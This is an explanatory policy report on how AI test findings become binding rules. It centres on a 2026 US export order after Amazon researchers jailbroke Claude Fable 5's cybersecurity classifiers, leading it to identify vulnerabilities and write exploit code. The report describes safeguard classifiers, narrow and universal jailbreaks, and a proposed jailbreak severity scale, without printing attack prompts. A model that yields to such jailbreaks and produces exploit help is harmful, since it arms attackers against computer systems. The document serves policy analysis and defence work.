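# Mechanisms for turning AI evaluation findings into binding rules quickly

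## How a test result becomes a binding rule, and how long it takes

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers, outside researchers and government bodies test them before and after release, for example to learn whether a model can help an attacker break into a computer network, or whether its safeguards hold against a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past them. A finding is a result from such a test, an audit or an incident report that bears on whether the model or its safeguards are acceptable. A finding alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce by penalty, order or refusal of permission, whether it covers one company or a whole industry. Governments have long turned findings into rules for aircraft, medicines and software, but their ordinary procedures take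 years, and AI developers now replace their best models every few months.

Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, after another 69 days (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI kept a similar pace, releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited group (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

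Several of these releases upgraded an existing model, and a test result for one version may well hold for the next, but it need not. For example, GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" cybersecurity level of its safety framework. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios also reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, so the interval between models is partly a company's choice.

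In the United States, an agency that wants to make a general rule ordinarily goes through notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a draft with its reasons and takes written comments from the public, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes a final text with answers to the significant objections, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The comment and waiting periods add up to only a few months. Most of the time goes into gathering evidence and estimating costs before the draft, getting the more important drafts through White House review, and answering objections well enough to survive a lawsuit. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012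 it reported an average of more than seven years for workplace safety standards, an unusually slow field. Agencies may skip the advance notice when they have "good cause", an exception that aviation regulators use for dangerous defects.

The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement, though one law may not be typical. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled the text in December 2023, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The three release intervals above average 76 days. At that rate, about 25 successive models would be released in the time the AI Act took, and about 19 in the four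 years an average US rule takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

The ratio overstates the problem in one respect, because a law against selling unsafe models does not need new text for each new model. New text is needed when evidence overturns something the law fixed, such as a required test or a dividing line, or when no existing law covers the danger.

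### The steps between finding and rule

Someone first has to make the finding. An AI developer has its model before anyone else does, so the company that a rule would burden often has the earliest evidence of a danger. Outsiders need money, skilled staff and access to the model to test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research, and that the speed of development makes it hard to produce evidence in time.

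The finding must then reach an authority that can act on it. This step can be short where the law requires reporting. EU laws on the digital resilience of financial firms and on the security of digital products require companies to report serious incidents within 24 to 72 hours. Where no duty exists, a company may report late or never. Incident-reporting duties also leave a gap for test results, because a laboratory test may reveal a serious weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article on AI models that control robots and other machines, distinguishes delay in observing a problem from delay in institutions' response to it. It proposes measuring the two separately, as reporting latency and institutional response time, but leaves the measurement to future pilot studies. The distinction is useful beyond robots, because faster lawmaking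 doesn't help a regulator who hasn't learned of the problem.

Next the authority has to decide whether to trust the result. It needs to establish whether the test measured a real danger or an artefact of the laboratory, whether another team can reproduce the result, and whether it applies to the version that customers use. The developer may dispute all of this, and it has better access to the facts than the authority does. If checking takes ten or eleven weeks, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

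An agency can act on a reliable finding only if a statute gives it a suitable power. Officials may spend weeks working out whether an old law on product safety or exports covers an AI model. If no existing law does, the legislature has to pass one, which takes years. Lawmakers or officials then draft the rule, consult on it and approve it by vote or signature, and companies usually get a transition period to prepare. Enforcing the rule takes staff, inspections and sometimes litigation. Finally, someone has to revise the rule when later evidence shows that it is too weak, too strict or irrelevant. Authorities often neglect this last step because an outdated rule rarely causes an emergency that forces them to review it.

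Under the AI Act, a warning about general-purpose models took five years to become enforceable rules, and more than half of that time came after politicians had agreed on what to do. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for screening job applicants and none for filtering spam, and it didn't say how to treat a model that can serve thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and other groups pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk, who works for the institute, counts about 28 months from the warning to the political agreement of December 2023, another 20 until the new duties applied, and 12 more until the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The warning was an argument about a draft law rather than a safety test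 finding, but it had to pass through the same stages.

### Four forms of binding rule

The quickest binding rule is an order to one company, because nobody has to draft rules for a whole industry and the evidence concerns a single product. Governments have already used such orders on frontier models. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have a history of being "pulled due to government directives". The June 2026 directive came within days of Fable 5's release. However, an order doesn't bind competitors, even if their models share the weakness, and the company may not get a hearing until after the order has taken effect.

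An authority can also update a list or a threshold under an existing rule. The legislature has already set the duty, so the update changes only who or what it covers. This is one use of delegated rulemaking, in which an agency or executive writes rules under power given to it by a legislature. In the EU the main form is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, the Commission can use delegated acts to add or remove product categories in the annexes, but not to rewrite the core definitions.

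A general rule sets detailed duties for every company in a class, and in the US it ordinarily goes through notice and comment. Companies know what is required of them, competitors face the same burden, and courts can review the record of comments. The drawback is the delay already described. A new statute is usually slower still, but it is the only one of the four forms that can create a new power. Governments can first issue an order to stop the immediate danger, then adopt a general rule or a statute to cover everyone else. However, the urgency may fade once the order has stopped the immediate danger.

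### Building revision into the law

Adaptive regulation is designed to be revised as evidence arrives, through a procedure fixed in advance. In *Adaptive Regulation*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) contrasts it with "future-proof" law, which lawmakers word broadly to cover technologies that do not exist yet. He argues that aiming for permanence is a mistake and that laws should specify how they will change.

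Schrepel scored eight EU digital laws, passed between 2022 and 2024, on 14 criteria. The criteria cover whether authorities monitor the law's effects, what triggers a revision, which parts can be changed and how, and whether any institution is responsible for learning from experience. Most of the laws require some data collection, and nearly all require reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives regulators anything close to a live data feed. Only the Chips Act, which covers semiconductors, and the AI Act set out indicators for judging how the law performs. For all eight laws, only the Commission can formally initiate a revision.

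The AI Act scores comparatively well, with a board that can recommend amendments and a yearly review of its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. But at one release every 76 days, nearly five models would appear between yearly reviews. The scores are also based on what the texts provide for, not on whether anyone has revised the rules quickly in practice.

Schrepel proposes splitting each law into layers, so that only the legislature can change core definitions and rights while an agency updates technical standards. Regulators would receive machine-readable data, continuously where feasible. A review would begin when a preset indicator crosses a threshold, such as a stated frequency of harmful incidents, or when there is an emergency of a kind named in the law. Reviews would also take place on a schedule, perhaps yearly for technical annexes and every five years for the core. Member states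 that together have at least 35% of the EU's population could demand a review too. A standing expert body for each law would keep a public log of every change and the reasons for it.

Companies may object that they cannot plan around a law that keeps changing. Schrepel accepts that constant change would undermine business planning, but answers that EU case law requires people to be able to know the extent of their obligations, and a changing law can meet that requirement if the conditions and steps for changing it are public. Schrepel's example is Amsterdam's sensor-driven traffic lights, whose timing responds to traffic without making cyclists and drivers less certain how to behave. The comparison is limited because a driver's duty at a red light stays the same whatever the timing, whereas a developer whose required safety test changes has different work to do. Schrepel is more convincing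 in arguing that a revision procedure must be able to both tighten and relax rules. A procedure that can only tighten them tends towards over-regulation, and one that can only relax them invites pressure from industry.

A George Washington University paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. It also warns that companies and others may react to regulation, for instance by circumventing it. This warning applies to AI because a developer who knows which test score triggers a new duty has a reason to train the model towards that test.

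Sunset clauses and conditional approvals also limit the damage of acting on incomplete evidence. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress included one in its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, then let the ban lapse ten years later. Such a clause makes it easier to adopt a rule on thin evidence because a mistaken rule will expire by itself, but a sound rule can expire in the same way. Conditional approval lets a company sell or release a product subject to further evidence or safeguards, and the authority can withdraw it. For example, a medicines agency may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, but require the manufacturer to complete a trial of whether patients live longer. The manufacturer must then produce evidence to keep its permission, whereas an authority must usually produce evidence itself before it can issue an order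 or a general rule.

Making rules quickly risks regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's. This can happen without bribery. An agency in a hurry and short of engineers might ask the largest developers to draft a safety test, and receive one that their own models already pass and that a smaller rival cannot afford to run. Schrepel sees the same difficulty in consultation generally, because it gives regulators practical knowledge they lack but also gives industry a way to influence the rules.

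Premature lock-in means fixing a test, threshold or safeguard in law before it is well understood, which makes it hard to change if it proves wrong. Compute thresholds, for example, determine which models face stricter duties by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers a question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this may weaken such thresholds. Waiting for better knowledge does not solve this problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma: governments can intervene early on but cannot foresee the effects, and once the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

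### Broad principles or specific rules

The more specific a requirement is, the more of its text an authority must rewrite when the evidence changes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific requirements for frontier AI should be. The options range from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities according to a named protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who is unsure which behaviour would best serve the aim.

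Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that the named protocol misses. Under the specific rule, a developer who has followed the protocol has complied, and the regulator must amend the protocol before it can demand more. Under the principle, the regulator can argue the same day that the model is not secure, but it must then win that argument against the developer while other companies wait to learn what "secure" means. A principle therefore takes less time to draft, but some of the time saved is lost in enforcement.

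Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum, on which each requirement can have its own place and can move. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and build up regulatory capacity urgently. Over time the regime should become more rule-based. They list the assumptions behind this advice:

- the risks are poorly understood and change rapidly;
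- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and access to information;
- regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
- developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. The weak point is that regulators with limited expertise would have to judge whether a company's safeguards satisfy an open-ended principle, which takes a great deal of expertise. If the new capacity arrives late, developers will in practice interpret the principle for themselves.

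Broad wording also has a limit that expertise cannot remove. Schrepel cites the AI Act's first draft as proof. Its drafters kept the categories deliberately general but assumed that every system has a purpose, and a model that can discuss a diagnosis, write fiction and produce software belongs to several categories or none. Interpretation could not fix this, so legislators had to add a new chapter. Schrepel argues that the fix succeeded only because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still a draft. Uuk views the episode more favourably, arguing that critics had spotted the gap long before ChatGPT and that the European institutions adapted the text as the technology changed. The two disagree about foresight, but in both accounts legislators made the change while the legislative process was still open, so it does not show how quickly the EU could make a comparable change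 to the Act now in force.

Five questions let us compare cases from fields as different as aviation and drug control. Is action triggered by a test score, a death, a complaint or an official's judgement? How strong must the evidence be, and who has to supply it? How many days pass before the duty binds? Where possible, this count starts on the day someone made the finding, because starting on the day the authority heard of it leaves out the time between the two. Who can contest the decision, and do they do so before or after it takes effect? Does the measure end by expiry, withdrawal or replacement with something more permanent, or does it stay in force because nobody is responsible for reviewing it?

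## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the testing framework around it

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department turned a report of a jailbreak into a binding order in about a day. The order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. At the time, the White House was setting up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Critics argue that after the order against Anthropic, no developer can treat that system as voluntary, and that the United States now licenses frontier models without a licensing law.

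### From release to withdrawal and back

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely. That prompted the White House to act, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design the testing system.

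A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who use it to defend computer systems.

Security researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the result to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government's order followed within about 24 hours, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own AI models.

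On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reasons and set no end date, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

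Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 alone, and only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Although Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which further partners would receive it.

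### The finding and the dispute over it

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic accepts that the technique worked but disputes that the result was dangerous.

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with less capable models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If so, an attacker who used the jailbreak could have got the same help from other models already available.

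The comparison covers only what the researchers elicited, and a jailbreak might also produce worse output that they didn't ask for. Anthropic replies that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It published no transcripts or success rates with this claim, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The claim does have some independent support. The R Street Institute, a think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

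Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, released on the evening of the order, described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company mentioned the exploit code only on 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. The later disclosure doesn't undermine the comparison, but it gives authorities a reason not to rely on a developer's first response.

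Officials gave a different account of the hours before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and calls the facts murky. The disagreement matters because it concerns whether the order was a last resort after a refusal or denied Anthropic any chance to fix the fault first. Anthropic said that by 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence.

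Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, represented the government at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but denied that the order was based on them. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

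CAISI has an agreement with Anthropic for testing before release, and US government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A day may therefore be enough to check one reported technique against existing results. But the government has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI reproduced the Amazon result, compared it with other models, or did either before Lutnick signed the letter.

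### The new safeguard and a scale for jailbreaks

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look like harmful cybersecurity work. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore get through only requests that would have been blocked as a precaution, without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when Anthropic restored the model.

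To get the order lifted, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure measures resistance to a technique the developer had already trained against, so it gives little indication of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. CAISI's reported verdict on the old safeguards is also hard to reconcile with the order. If the safeguards were extraordinarily strong on 12 June, officials must have judged even a narrow gap unacceptable in a model this capable. That standard is defensible, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all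 but the most skilled human experts, but it is very strict. Anthropic argued on the day of the order that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Neither side had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

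- capability gain, or how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right, and low on breadth if it unlocked only one behaviour. It could still score high on the other two criteria, because a simple trick is easy to use and to find. Anthropic has not proposed a formula for combining the scores or a score at which a government should act. It promises to begin deploying provisional defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It has also set up round-the-clock monitoring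 of its jailbreak reporting channels and a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

A shared scale would have given officials and the company something specific to argue about in June. It could also serve as the kind of preset trigger for review that Schrepel proposes. Capability gain is the criterion most open to dispute because it depends on which rival models the scorer chooses for comparison. As those models improve, a jailbreak rated severe in June may be rated trivial in December, even though an attacker can do the same harm with it. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models that would be scored on it, which gives the government a reason to have CAISI or another outside body do the scoring.

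### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

The Commerce Department normally uses export controls to keep goods and technology with military uses away from foreign adversaries. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS implements through the Export Administration Regulations. An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without notice and comment. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national.

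Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, 15 CFR 744.22(b), allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or the countries in two further groups. The order reached beyond these countries, covering even a Canadian programmer in Toronto and a Japanese engineer in Anthropic's own offices. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. Rozenshtein expects that the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards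 could not reliably hold back dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend partly on the disputed test result.

The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It permits interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", in FindLaw's copy of the text. This is good textual support for acting by letter, but the same sentence limits the controls to technologies identified under the preceding subsection, which calls for an interagency process with notice and comment. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. They also asked which test reports supported the order, whether other models had the same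 capability, and what would persuade him to lift it.

Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter. His answer describes the usual practice for such letters but does not settle whether section 4817 required the departments to identify the technology first.

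A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if a "release" reveals the technology. A chatbot's user sees neither weights nor source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary use as a release, and notes that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough.

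BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill's supporters evidently believed BIS lacked this power.

The government could reply that foreign developers can query a model on a massive scale and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation, so access might in time transfer the technology itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from ordinary finished software, yet the regulations do not treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

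The government's second argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A sufficiently capable model might supply such information about a weapon, for example, and Just Security argues in an analysis of model outputs that an adversary can extract it without obtaining the weights. This argument is more promising than the first, but it fits the June letter poorly. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer, and he did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone to make.

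The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But Rozenshtein notes that barring them could backfire by excluding some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. BIS also had an option that would have treated developers alike. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish technical parameters for models of concern in a holding category that the regulations provide for items not yet classified. Every company would then know which models were covered.

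No court ruled on any of this. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with Canadian developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 Act and that no other law authorised the order. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an announcement by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

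As a result, no court judgment prevents the Commerce Department from using the same legal theory again. A company that can negotiate its way back to the market within weeks has little reason to spend years suing the department whose permission it needs. Customers also have a reason to sue, but they lose interest once the service returns.

### The voluntary framework

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before Lutnick's letter. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The order also covers the government's own cyber defences, and CISA's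 directive of 10 June is part of that effort.

A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

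Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws. Lutnick's letter ten days later therefore went against the spirit of the order but did not formally contradict it.

CAISI has a smaller formal role than Kessler's testimony might suggest. The order gives the NSA the decision about coverage and names only CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a consultee. Still, CAISI has much of the government's practical experience. Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations, as well as pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. He also reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million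 since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. CAISI cannot restrict a model it finds dangerous, but it can report the danger to BIS, which has the legal power to do so.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House said it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but still had not released it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models it covers and whether companies may also share those models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

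The public knows the framework's contents only through people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models. During the review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials have encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the results more likely to apply to the version customers receive.

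The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. This makes some sense, because no order can recall copies that are already on thousands of computers. But it also makes testing before release more valuable for open models than for closed ones like Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off within hours. The exclusion may also encourage some companies to publish their weights to avoid review. Before the framework was written, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers stay away, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

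OpenAI went through a government review before the framework was ready. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Axios reported a "green light" from the administration on 8 July. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. No public report describes a legal order to OpenAI, a penalty or a test that GPT-5.6 failed.

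### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not sell its product until an authority gives permission. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic was literally in this position with foreign users, and in practice with American users too. It is harder to say whether other developers are now in the same position.

Several commentators believe that these steps amount to a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the executive order as "de facto involuntary licensing" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to be licensed. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, also argues that the order against Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework have together created a licensing system, although no single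 step did so. Kessler gave this reading some support in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

However, no developer has a legal duty to submit a model, and no published rule penalises one that declines. The administration could not create such a duty by itself. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without plausible backing in statute. Lutnick has sent only one known letter of this kind, and he withdrew it once Anthropic had improved the safeguard. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence of compulsion, because a company may want to please a government that is also a customer.

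The evidence points to an approval system for a handful of companies that rests on a threat instead of a legal duty. The strength of that threat depends on an untested legal theory. A developer with a covered model could refuse the review and release the model anyway. BIS could then send another is-informed letter, which the developer could challenge with the arguments that Legion raised. No company is known to have tried this. The risk of losing the market for several weeks, when rivals release new models every two or three months, is probably enough to discourage it. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description for the leading closed developers, but not for the whole industry. The system is still weaker than a statute because a single court ruling could remove the threat.

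There are serious reasons to act quickly and keep some things secret. If a jailbreak really exposed the abilities of Mythos 5, attackers could use it during a month of public comment. Publishing the evidence could teach them the technique. A secret benchmark is harder for developers to train towards, and it conceals which vulnerabilities the NSA already knows about. A letter to one company is also easy to withdraw, as Lutnick showed. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

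These reasons support keeping exploits and test questions secret, but they don't explain why the administration withholds the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the means of appeal. Companies need this information to comply, and attackers learn nothing useful from it. The reasons also don't explain why Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specifics. Anthropic already had the model and was the only party able to repair its safeguards, so withholding the details could only delay the repair. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

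Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out bad motives. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The administration may have acted only on the technical evidence, but without published criteria it cannot convincingly show that it would have treated another company the same way. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, warns that US allies who build their operations on American models are now vulnerable because they depend on them.

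Tech Policy Press describes how such a system can grow without anyone designing it. Officials make one urgent decision, companies treat it as a precedent, and after several decisions the precedents work like a rule. This is faster than notice and comment, and with a new technology it may be unavoidable at first. But nobody has collected public comments or answered objections, and there is no text for a later official to amend or a court to review.

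Rasser proposes a statute that would keep most of the speed of the 2026 order. A new agency, built around CAISI, could open an emergency review of a specific claim and finish it within 72 hours. It could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and published a written decision within 30 days. Greater dangers would bring stricter remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in attackers' capabilities would lead to restricted access and more detailed logs. Emergency orders would be reserved for acute threats to national security. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would have called for a patch, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic made it. If the government's account is right, a temporary restriction would have been justified, but officials would have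 had to give their reasons by mid-July.

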